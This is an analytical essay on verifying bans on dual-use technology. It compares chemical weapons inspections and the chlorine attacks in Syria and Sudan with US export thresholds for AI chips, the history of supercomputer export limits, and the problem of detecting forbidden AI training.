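A factory that makes pesticides or flame retardants may have most of the equipment and skills needed to make a nerve agent. The convention therefore has a category for ordinary plants, called other chemical production facilities. A state must declare any site that produced more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (roughly, identifiable carbon compounds) in the previous year. The threshold falls to 30 tonnes for a single such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements. Sites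 that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. A plant that makes only chlorine is also outside this category, because chlorine contains no carbon.

National authorities collect the information, and the OPCW then chooses which sites to visit, partly at random for the two largest categories. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. British law also requires a licence even to possess certain very toxic chemicals.

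| Type of site | Open to inspection at the end of 2024 | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

States had declared 4,617 sites in the last category, of which 4,441 were large enough for inspection. At the 2024 rate, the OPCW would need about 32 years to visit each of those 4,441 once. It carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and 200 in 2024.

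At an ordinary plant, inspectors compare what they see with the declaration and look in particular for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Identifying substances is easier than determining what the plant is for, and it works as a substitute because a Schedule 1 chemical in a pesticide factory has almost no innocent explanation. An inspection cannot show that the owner will not convert the plant next month, and looking for the chemical itself would not help with chlorine, which many factories have good reason to keep.

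In 200 inspections in 2024, inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubts about compliance. They found issues that needed further attention in 11 inspections and recommended fuller declarations after 108. They visited three ordinary plants by mistake, because errors in the declarations had made the sites look inspectable. Only six inspections involved taking and analysing samples. These results are mildly reassuring about the plants the inspectors visited, but a government that meant to misuse one of the others faced only about a 3% chance of a routine visit that year.

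The convention has a stronger tool, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection in any other member state. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. According to the OPCW, no state had asked for one by October 2025.

### The evidence from Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, and an international mission removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents that Syria had declared. Syria could still hold chlorine for civilian use. The OPCW documented many later uses of chemical weapons there and in some cases attributed them to the Syrian armed forces.

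The best-known chlorine case is the attack on Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. In January 2023 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings, killing 43 people whom the team could name. Laboratories had detected chlorinated compounds in samples from the site. The team also used witness statements, satellite images and computer simulations of how the cylinders fell and how the gas spread.

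The main dispute about Douma was over what people had done there. Syria and Russia said that opponents had staged the scene. An engineering assessment leaked from inside the OPCW in 2019 concluded that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand. There were two cylinders in the buildings under both accounts, so finding them could not settle the dispute. The team had to work out how they got there, and its analysis of the damage supported a fall from the air.

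Sulfur mustard is stronger evidence of a violation than chlorine is. The OPCW reported in February 2024 that Islamic State units had fired mustard at the town of Marea in 2015. A field hospital treated 55 casualties, at least 11 of whom had symptoms consistent with exposure. Once investigators establish that a shell contained mustard, they know that somebody has broken the ban, though they still have to find out who. If they find a chlorine cylinder, they also have to find out whether anyone has broken the ban at all.

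Evidence of an act can also be insufficient. In 2024 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported on three alleged attacks from 2017, and in each case it had too little information to determine that anyone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. Regular access to suspicious buildings did not always help inspectors establish a chemical's purpose, even when they found the chemical. At a Syrian research centre in September 2022, inspectors noticed a dual-use chemical and asked where it came from and what it was for. They asked again in November 2024 and learned nothing new.

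In April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW, a real but modest penalty. Syria's government fell in December 2024 because it lost a war.

### The evidence from Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In April 2025 the United States determined that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in 2024, but officials published little evidence, as Semafor's *New dossier sheds light on Sudan chemical weapons allegations* (2026) notes. Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Sudan replied, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Sudan calls the American allegations "baseless", and in September 2025 it said its own investigation had found no evidence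 of chemical contamination in Khartoum state.

The broadcaster France 24 published the first detailed evidence in October 2025, drawing on footage, open records and five experts. Kimball (2026), in *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*, describes it as strong evidence of two attacks near the al-Jaili oil refinery, on 5 and 13 September 2024. The Jordan Times' *Sudan army used chlorine twice in Khartoum area attacks in 2024* reports that one video shows a yellow cloud coming from an industrial chlorine barrel that had evidently fallen from a plane onto a military base.

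The barrel by itself was weak evidence. ADF's *Evidence Supports Claim That Sudan Army Used Chlorine Gas Against RSF* (2025) reports that Dan Kaszeta, a specialist in chemical defence, identified such barrels as chlorine cylinders of a type used worldwide for water treatment. Markings on one linked it to an August 2024 shipment from India to Port Sudan of chlorine meant for drinking water. The research group C4ADS used trade data to help identify the exporter, which makes chlorine for water treatment and other legitimate purposes, so the records pointed to a lawful sale. Refineries also use chlorine to keep their cooling water clean, so a cylinder near one might have an innocent explanation. The barrel's fall from a plane is much harder to explain innocently, particularly since the RSF held the area at the time.

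Osman's *Leaked files shed new light on Sudan Army's alleged chemical weapons program* summarises reports that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* published in September 2026 on about 150 leaked files and thousands of text messages from officers' phones. In one voice message a brigadier says of a water treatment plant in Omdurman: "Al-Manara has some of those cylinders, and we took them from there." The Red Cross had given that plant 30 chlorine cylinders in 2023. In another message, which describes an attack on RSF fighters at the refinery, he writes, "They drank the gas." If the messages are genuine, they show what the officers intended to do with the chlorine, which nobody could have learned from the cylinders alone. In that case, the chlorine became a chemical weapon under Article II when the officers took it to make bombs, before they had filled any.

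One reason for caution is that security officials from an unnamed Middle Eastern country supplied the files, according to Semafor, and several governments in the region have taken sides in the war. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Trove of documents reveals alleged chemical weapons stockpile in Sudan* (2026) said that visual evidence alone could not definitively verify the stockpile, though the signs were strongly consistent with a weapons programme. Harding (2026), in *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used*, reports a similar judgement that the case on the refinery attack is circumstantial but very strong. Experts who spoke to the *New York Times* wanted an independent investigation on the ground.

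The OPCW is still considering the case. On 23 November 2026 its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said it had offered Sudan technical help to investigate the reports, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Sudan has a seat on the Executive Council, which is examining the allegations. It will lose the seat in May 2027, according to Matiashe's *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026). Sudan told the same conference that a national committee had begun to check the claims. According to the leaked files, the brigadier who ran the programme advised the army's internal inquiry.

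The United States has imposed sanctions on Sudan without waiting for the OPCW. A further round took effect on 20 July 2026 and bars airlines owned by Sudan's government from flying to or from the United States, according to Flatoff (2026), in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*. A ban on a purpose can therefore have legal consequences even when the substance is not on any list. But routine inspections were unlikely to give warning, because they did not cover chlorine for drinking water.

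### Traces that a computation may not leave

States could write a similar rule for AI chips, forbidding any large computation that does not serve a permitted purpose. The rule on chlorine suggests that this could work as law, even though chlorine and chips are both widely used and their permitted and forbidden uses are hard to tell apart. Enforcement would be harder for chips. Investigators in Syria and Sudan could draw on evidence from injured people, damaged buildings, marked cylinders and, in Syria, chemical samples. A forbidden training run might injure nobody while it was running, and it produces a file of weights that the owner can copy elsewhere and then delete from the original machine.

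Some of the Sudanese evidence would have a counterpart in an AI case. The clearest signs of intent came from officers' phones, and engineers who train a forbidden model will presumably also write to one another. Investigators could look for purchase records and witnesses too. The nearest equivalent to a chlorine bomb would be the training program and its data, but these are files, which an inspector walking through a data centre would not see.

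The test of quantities also works less well for chips. A water treatment plant uses up its chlorine, so an inspector can compare the amount it buys with the amount of water it treats. Chips can be reused. Suppose a company needs 10,000 chips to answer its users at the busiest hour, but on average those users keep only 60% of them busy. The spare time is equivalent to 4,000 chips running around the clock, and the company could use it for forbidden training without owning more chips than its permitted business requires.

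Delay also matters more with AI. The OPCW took almost five years to name those responsible for the chlorine attack in Douma. A late finding can still discourage the next chlorine attack. But if a rule is meant to stop anyone from creating a particular kind of AI model, a finding five years later would come long after people had started using the model.

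## Graphics cards that both play games and run AI

Millions of people use games consoles and graphics cards harmlessly, but armies can use them too, and the same is true of chlorine. Governments began trying to control products with both civilian and military uses long before AI chips became important.

### Two games consoles

Sony began selling the PlayStation 2 in Japan on 4 March 2000 and sold about 1.4 million in the first month. In April the Japanese Trade Ministry put the console under export control. The Los Angeles Times article *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* cited Japanese press reports that parts of the console could process high-quality images as quickly as a small supercomputer, and that this would be useful for guiding missiles. Exporters needed a licence to ship more than $472 worth of goods with possible military uses. A console cost $376,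 so a traveller could take one out of Japan freely but needed permission for two. The maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of $18,900.

The reports describe concern about what the components could do but mention no case of anyone building them into a weapon. DVD Review's *Does the Cold War loom again as Japan restricts export of Playstation* gives the console's official label as "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons". The ministry soon relaxed the procedure. The trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, explained that the console was "after all, a general-purpose product", according to DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?*, and Hong, of the games industry site Gamasutra, reported that the ministry had reclassified it. The console itself had not changed, and officials had called it "general-purpose" both when they restricted it and when they relaxed the procedure,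 so the term had little effect on how they treated it.

Ten years later, the US Air Force showed that the ministry's worry had some basis. *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010) describes the Condor Cluster, a supercomputer that an Air Force laboratory built from ordinary commercial parts, including 1,716 PlayStation 3 consoles. It performed about 500 trillion operations a second, making it roughly the 35th-fastest computer in the world. It cost $2 million, whereas the cheapest comparable machines cost $50 million to $80 million. *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010) adds that it also had 168 graphics processors, and servers that each coordinated 22 consoles. The Air Force could build Condor so cheaply because the games market had already paid to develop the hardware.

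An inspector who found one PlayStation 3 would learn nothing about military computing. An inspector who found the Air Force's Condor, a room of 1,716 consoles wired to servers, could tell that it wasn't for playing games but not what it was for. The Air Force used Condor to analyse pictures from spy planes and to reconstruct damaged text. It later opened the machine to universities, and researchers published results in astrophysics, according to Government Technology's *PlayStation 3 Clusters Providing Low-Cost Supercomputing to Universities*.

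GamesRadar's *US Air Force builds super-computer out of PS3s* reports that the laboratory bought older PlayStation 3s because the newer Slim version did not allow users to install Linux. Sony had made the newer console much less useful for supercomputing, though customers could still play games on it.

### How the 2023 rule measures a chip

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised the rule a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the first rule were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips it controlled. The bureau worried that advanced models could help China design weapons, plan military operations and carry out cyber attacks.

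The 2022 rule had included a test of how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia had responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its data-centre chips with slower links. The revised rule dropped that test, as the National Law Review notes, and relies on two measures of the chip itself. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

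A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula contains a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Many chips do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the bit length gives them the same score for both. A chip has a TPP of 4,800 if it does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

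The rule uses the theoretical peak speed that the manufacturer advertises, but excludes any gain from "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Nvidia often quotes speeds with sparsity, which doubles the figure.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres (leaving out parts made with an older kind of transistor). The bureau added it to stop buyers from replacing one large data-centre chip with several smaller ones. If a company divides a design with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 mm² into three equal chips, each has a TPP of 2,000, well below 4,800, but the density is still 7.5.

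The strictest tier of the rule covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it includes the three smaller chips. A lower tier covers somewhat slower or less dense chips. To escape both tiers, the company would have to spread each of the three chips over more than 625 mm², which would make them expensive. It could instead divide the design into four chips with a TPP of 1,500 each, since chips below 1,600 are exempt at any density, but its customers would then have more chips to connect.

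The export rule exempts chips, including gaming cards, that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800, whatever their performance density. An exporter can ship a gaming chip at or above 4,800 to China if it notifies the bureau, the bureau raises no objection within 25 days, and the buyer is not a military user. Data-centre chips in the strictest tier need a licence, which the bureau by default refuses for China.

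### From the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090

A modern gaming card has circuits for AI because games use AI. According to Nvidia's description of the RTX 40 series, its DLSS feature draws a game at low resolution and uses an AI model to sharpen the picture. The third version also generates whole frames between the ones the game draws. In 2022, some version of DLSS was used in 216 games and applications. A card running a game may therefore also be running an AI model, so an inspector could not tell a gamer from an AI developer by checking whether the AI circuits were in use.

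The RTX 4090, which Nvidia launched in 2022, performs up to 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to *RTX 4090*, a specification page by the computing rental company Vast.ai. Its TPP is 330.3 × 16, or about 5,285, which is 10% above the threshold. Multiplying the 8-bit figure, 660.6 trillion operations a second, by 8 gives the same TPP.

Nvidia then made the RTX 4090D for China. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024) lists 128 blocks of processing circuits for the RTX 4090 and 114 for the RTX 4090D, with the same memory and top clock speed. Multiplying the RTX 4090's score of 5,285 by 114/128 gives 4,707 for the RTX 4090D, about 2% below the export limit.

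The lost circuits made little difference to users. The Chinese reviewer Expreview tested the card in 16 games and found it 5.5% slower on average, according to TweakTown's *GALAX GeForce RTX 4090D is 5% slower for gaming*. It was about 6% slower in AI and productivity work overall, and about 10% slower in some tests with the image generator Stable Diffusion and the 3D program Blender. Tom's Hardware reports that owners could match the RTX 4090 by overclocking the card, or running it faster than its maker's setting. Raising the clock speed from 2,520 MHz to about 2,570 MHz would bring the RTX 4090D's real peak up to a TPP of 4,800. The rule doesn't account for overclocking because it uses the performance the manufacturer claims.

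| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Performance density | TPP of 4,800 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | yes |
| RTX 4090D | gaming in China | 4,707 | 7.7 | no |
| RTX 5090 | gaming | 6,704 | 8.9 | yes |
| RTX 5090D | gaming in China | 4,750 | 6.3 | no |
| H100 | data centres | about 15,800 | 19 | yes |

The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is three times that of the RTX 4090, but it is about six times as fast for training. Training software usually keeps its running totals at 32 bits to limit rounding errors. This halves the RTX 4090's speed, to 165 trillion operations a second, but does not slow the H100. TPP counts only a chip's highest speed, so it overstates how fast the gaming card is for training.

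For the next generation, Nvidia found a way to reduce AI performance without reducing graphics performance. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations a second. That figure counts 4-bit operations and is doubled by sparsity, so the TPP is half of 3,352, times 4, or 6,704. The 16-bit speed of 419 trillion in HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* gives the same TPP. 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reports that the Chinese version, the RTX 5090D, has almost identical specifications but does only 2,375 trillion AI operations a second, 29% fewer. Its TPP is therefore 4,750, 1% below the line. This means gaming and AI performance are easier to separate than the RTX 4090D suggests, although the RTX 5090D still does slightly more AI arithmetic than the RTX 4090D.

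Nvidia later released a second Chinese version, the RTX 5090D V2, with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. 3DTested's *Early RTX 5090D V2 benchmarks suggest that maybe 384-bit memory is just* describes it as another card made to comply with US export rules. Khan's *China-Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Gaming Performance* reports that it was about 2% slower than the first version in games and up to 10% slower in AI. Export limits now covered memory as well as computing power. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider licences for China case by case for certain chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, so TPP remains in use, though with a much higher threshold.

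Companies that design chips to just meet an export limit risk having the limit tightened. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) quotes Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warning that if a company redesigned a chip to stay just inside the limit and still do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". In April 2024 PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware both reported that the government had banned the RTX 4090D, and both had to correct their stories. They had misread a limit for whole computers, which is based on the speed of 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations often need that precision, but games rarely do, and the RTX 4090D can do only 1.15 trillion such operations a second. That is extremely slow by a measure meant for older kinds of supercomputing, although the card is close to the limit on the measure meant for AI.

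### What a marketing description shows

The RTX 4090D's TPP is below 4,800, but its density is above 5.92, which is high enough for the strictest tier. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 GPU Family Specifications* gives the chip's area as 608.5 mm², so the density is 4,707 ÷ 608.5, or about 7.7. The card is exempt because it is a gaming product that Nvidia neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

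The same chip design can be on either side of that distinction. The RTX 4090 contains a chip called the AD102. Nvidia also puts the AD102 in the L40, a data-centre card, and the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090*. An inspector who examined only the chip would have trouble telling which rule applied, because that depends on the rest of the card and on what the manufacturer has said about it.

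The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) requires exporters who use the notification procedure to submit a data sheet or other document showing what the product was designed for and how the company markets it. The bureau says on a separate page that the document should show, in particular, whether the product is for data centres or consumers.

A marketing description is evidence about the seller's intended customers. It has some value, because most people who buy gaming cards presumably play games. It is also hard for a large company to fake, since Nvidia could not advertise a card to thousands of data-centre customers without the bureau noticing. The word "designed" also covers physical features, such as display sockets and the type of cooling.

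Selling a card as a gaming product is only weak evidence of what a particular buyer will do with it. Nvidia sells the RTX 4090 as a gaming card, but Vast.ai advertises it for rent to people who want computing power. A buyer who wants 10,000 cards for forbidden training can buy the gaming version, because the label doesn't limit the calculations the card can do, whereas a shell built to spread gas is useless for anything else.

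The threshold of 4,800 makes up for some of this weakness. By combining it with the marketing test, the bureau accepts that buyers may misuse gaming cards but limits how much each card can do. This makes sense if the main worry is very large training runs, because a buyer using less powerful cards would need more of them, more electricity and more connections between them.

### What gaming cards lack

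There is a strong case that gaming cards are a poor substitute for data-centre chips in training the most capable models. Such training needs a lot of memory and fast connections among thousands of chips, and TPP measures neither.

A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory for each weight in the model, to hold the weight, the latest adjustment to it and a record of earlier adjustments. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, enough for 1.5 billion weights. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes, enough for 5 billion. A model with a trillion weights would fill about 670 RTX 4090s or 200 H100s, and the data passing through it would need more memory.

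Chips that train a model together also have to share their results. Suppose several chips each train a copy of a billion-weight model on different examples. After each step they combine their adjustments to the weights, which come to 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. H100s in the same server can send one another that much data in about 4 milliseconds over special links. The RTX 4090 lacks these links and would take about 60 milliseconds over its ordinary connection to the computer. Over a home internet connection of one gigabit a second, the same transfer would take 16 seconds, and the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. Engineers can make the exchanges less frequent or compress the data, but then the copies become less alike or the adjustments lose detail, which can make training less effective.

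Prices suggest that companies care about these differences. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100 at $40,000. The RTX 4090 cost $1,599 at launch, so the six cards that match an H100's training arithmetic would cost less than $10,000. AI companies have still bought H100s in enormous numbers. Nvidia's market power may explain part of the premium, but memory and fast links are probably worth a great deal to these buyers. The Air Force could use cheaper consoles for Condor because, as its director told Graham, they suited the laboratory's particular applications.

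A determined government might accept the inefficiency of gaming cards, but it would need a great many of them. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and has to finish in 100 days. If each RTX 4090 achieves 30% of its peak training speed, which is generous given the slow connections between cards, the run needs about 234,000 cards. At 450 watts each, they would draw about 105 megawatts, not counting cooling. At the same 30%, about 39,000 H100s could do the work, drawing about 27 megawatts. Anyone who used gaming cards to avoid attention would therefore need a site that was easier to find. Spreading the cards among thousands of buildings would hide them better but slow the exchange of data between them.

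The same Astral Codex Ten essay discusses Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly by tracking AI chips. The essay says Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. It argues that even the Chinese government could not assemble so many devices secretly. The essay does not give the calculation behind the estimate, which must depend heavily on how fast the devices are and how well they can work together. The world has several billion phones and computers, so 5 to 10% would be hundreds of millions of devices, most of them far slower than a high-end gaming card. The estimate is therefore reassuring about ordinary laptops, but less informative about someone who buys only the fastest cards and puts them in one building.

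Astral Codex Ten also reports that the largest successful decentralised training run, in which the chips are in different places, has so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. That run used proper AI chips, so consumer hardware would presumably have done worse. A lack of money, as well as slow connections, may explain part of the gap. But AI chips are expensive and China has had trouble getting them, so many people have had good reason to try training large models on scattered hardware. If it were easy, somebody would probably have got further by now.

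The share of the world's computing power in gaming cards is hard to determine because Epoch AI's estimates of who uses AI chips focus on large companies, and home users' graphics cards don't appear in company accounts. As a rough illustration, ten million cards as fast as the RTX 4090 would equal about 3.3 million H100s by TPP, nearly twice what OpenAI had access to at the end of 2025. Their owners could not combine them into anything like OpenAI's fleet, but a treaty that counted only TPP would treat the two as comparable.

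The case against worrying about gaming cards also applies mainly to training. Running a finished model requires much less memory, because the computer no longer has to store adjustments to the weights. If each weight takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, 24 gigabytes can hold almost 48 billion weights, though the text being processed also needs some of that space. A rule against training frontier models could therefore exempt most gaming cards, but a rule against running a particular model, such as a stolen one, would have to account for them if the model was small enough to fit.

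The amount of consumer hardware may eventually become a problem even for training. Astral Codex Ten says that at current growth rates, the total computing power of consumer hardware would reach twice today's level in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI greatly accelerated the economy. Plan A suggests that if production were on course for such a doubling, governments might have to cap production with tradable permits or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so they could not train AI.

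## Supercomputers shared by science, weapons simulation and AI

For decades before the AI chip rules of 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of computers above a certain speed, but consumer hardware repeatedly reached that limit.

### Speed limits before AI

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded CoCom, a committee that coordinated what its members could sell to the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s they controlled exports of nearly every computer. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how personal computers made this impractical, because factories in many countries were making them by the million. In January 1985 the US Commerce Department let companies export the first of them freely, including the IBM PC-XT, but kept its controls on the fastest machines. The United States and Japan had agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales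 of about ten named models of these. In 1991 they replaced the names with a speed threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

Officials worried about particular uses of these machines, above all designing nuclear weapons and missiles, breaking codes and tracking submarines. Goodman and colleagues argue that limiting speed makes sense only if important military problems require fast computers, hostile states have the skill to work on those problems, and the machines are hard to get by other means. They think all three conditions were met during the Cold War, when there were few known cases of a hostile state secretly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer.

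Officials checked more than a supercomputer's speed. A licence for a riskier buyer could require round-the-clock surveillance, limits on which staff could use the machine, or audit software that reviewed records of its activity. Such conditions would be pointless if officials could tell what an owner was computing just from where the supercomputer was.

CoCom dissolved in 1994. Two years later a larger group of states created the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists of sensitive goods but each decide what to license. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, traces how the American limit rose over the same years. The first two figures below applied to most countries, and the later ones to countries such as Russia and China.

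| Year | Civilian buyers needed a licence above |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

### How ordinary machines passed the limits

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years, doubling about every 13 months. Processors were improving so fast that an office computer bought in 2004, at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, would have needed a supercomputer licence ten years earlier.

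Officials mostly set the export limit to follow the market. In August 2000 the industry expected computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, and the Clinton administration set the limit at 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, criticised the reasoning. The President's justification mentioned only 22 of the 172 military applications that an earlier study had identified as running on computers up to the new limit, and it did not assess how American security would be affected if other countries could run them.

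The auditors objected mainly that buyers could link ordinary machines together. People had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, including one at a research centre in India. A computer with four of the newest processors was rated at about 24,000 MTOPS, so a buyer could get 72,000 on paper from three of them without needing a licence for any. The auditors quoted an analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

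Adding up the ratings of a cluster's machines exaggerates what it can do. The machines exchange data more slowly than the parts of a supercomputer do, which matters mainly when each piece of the work depends on its neighbours. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that clusters were easier to build than to operate. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) had concluded that hardware controls were still viable, though much weaker than before. Two years later, GAO called them ineffective. The two judgements are closer than they sound, because the 1998 study had also found that it was increasingly hard to name a vital military use that needed a computer officials could still control.

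The government sometimes relaxed the limit too early. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched the performance of a server with 32 Intel Itanium processors, a type of system that officials expected to become common. IT World Canada reports that when the auditors surveyed ten companies that year, only Unisys had such a system.

From 1996 to 2000 the rules also depended on the buyer. A civilian firm in Russia could buy a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while a military buyer needed a licence for anything above 2,000. Sixteen IBM computers nevertheless reached Arzamas-16, the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. The United States demanded them back. After two years of negotiation, Russia instead moved them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. The computers could still do weapons work there, so the settlement depended on the assurance about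 who would use them. Such assurances were hard to check. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that about 700 inspections of exported computers in China were overdue, though some of the machines had become too slow to need one. The official also said that Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced computers with possible military uses.

In 2006 the United States adopted a new measure that the Wassenaar members had agreed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure also counted operations on short numbers. Cheap processors had acquired many such operations for handling sound and video, and these inflated some machines' scores for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits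 or more:

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × 64-bit operations per second, in trillions)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for others, because vector machines came closer to their theoretical speed in practice. The limit was initially 0.75, which an ordinary cluster would reach at 2.5 trillion operations a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the limit from 29 to 70, partly because servers that companies were buying for databases and bank transactions were again getting close to it.

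AI runs mostly on arithmetic on short numbers, which the bureau stopped counting in 2006. The bureau's measure for AI chips, total processing performance, includes it again.

### The same chips for climate, brains and bombs

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, was the fifth-fastest computer on the November 2026 TOP500 list, a public ranking by speed in 64-bit arithmetic. It has about 24,000 of Nvidia's GH200 superchips, according to Helmholtz's *JUPITER is Europe's fastest supercomputer*. Each superchip combines an ordinary processor with an AI chip of the same generation as the H100. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* reports that the machine performs a billion billion 64-bit operations a second and draws 15.8 megawatts. It can do about 40 times as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers.

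Climate scientists have used 20,480 of these superchips to simulate the whole Earth at a resolution of one kilometre, covering about 146 days of climate in 24 hours of computing. Neuroscientists used 4,096 of them for less than five days to train CytoNet, an AI model that learns brain structure from images of 21 donated brains. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes both projects. Switching between them required no new hardware. CytoNet's training is also hard to classify because it was both neuroscience and AI training.

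Helmholtz says that the whole of JUPITER could train the largest language models in less than a week. This must refer to models well below today's frontier. At 30% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in a week, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than five months. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 70 times JUPITER's computing power. A public science machine of this size could still exceed a treaty's limit if that limit were set low enough.

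JUPITER's operators know a good deal about its uses because scientists have to apply for time. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, and the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, its German counterpart, each award time after experts review written proposals. Slides from ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, list 18 German and 15 European projects among the early users, and describe an "AI Factory" meant to help companies in fields from healthcare to finance. NVIDIA lists language models for European languages among the machine's purposes. An inspector could compare the proposals with the operator's log of which project used which chips and for how long. That would be useful evidence, but it relies on paperwork, and the log doesn't prove what a project's program did.

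El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, was second on the same list, with 1.8 billion billion operations a second. It has about 44,000 of AMD's MI300A chips, which also combine an ordinary processor with an accelerator. The US government paid for it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so that it can maintain its arsenal without test explosions, and the three American weapons laboratories share the time. Before El Capitan moved to classified work, researchers used it to simulate tsunamis off the Pacific coast and won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for scientific computing. Livermore also runs Tuolumne, a smaller machine with the same chips, for unclassified research. An inspector given chips from both machines could not tell which machine had simulated a warhead. The visible differences would be in the guards, networks and staff clearances.

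Los Alamos has used Venado, a supercomputer that contains Nvidia's GH200 superchips, for classified weapons research, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models there. Weapons laboratories therefore use AI as well as simulation.

The fastest machine on the list has no AI accelerators. China's LineShine, in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 and kept it in November with 2.198 billion billion operations a second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that US export controls prevented its builders from using American graphics processors. They used a Chinese processor with 304 cores instead. The machine's 13,789,440 cores amount to 45,360 processors, slightly more than the number of chips in El Capitan.

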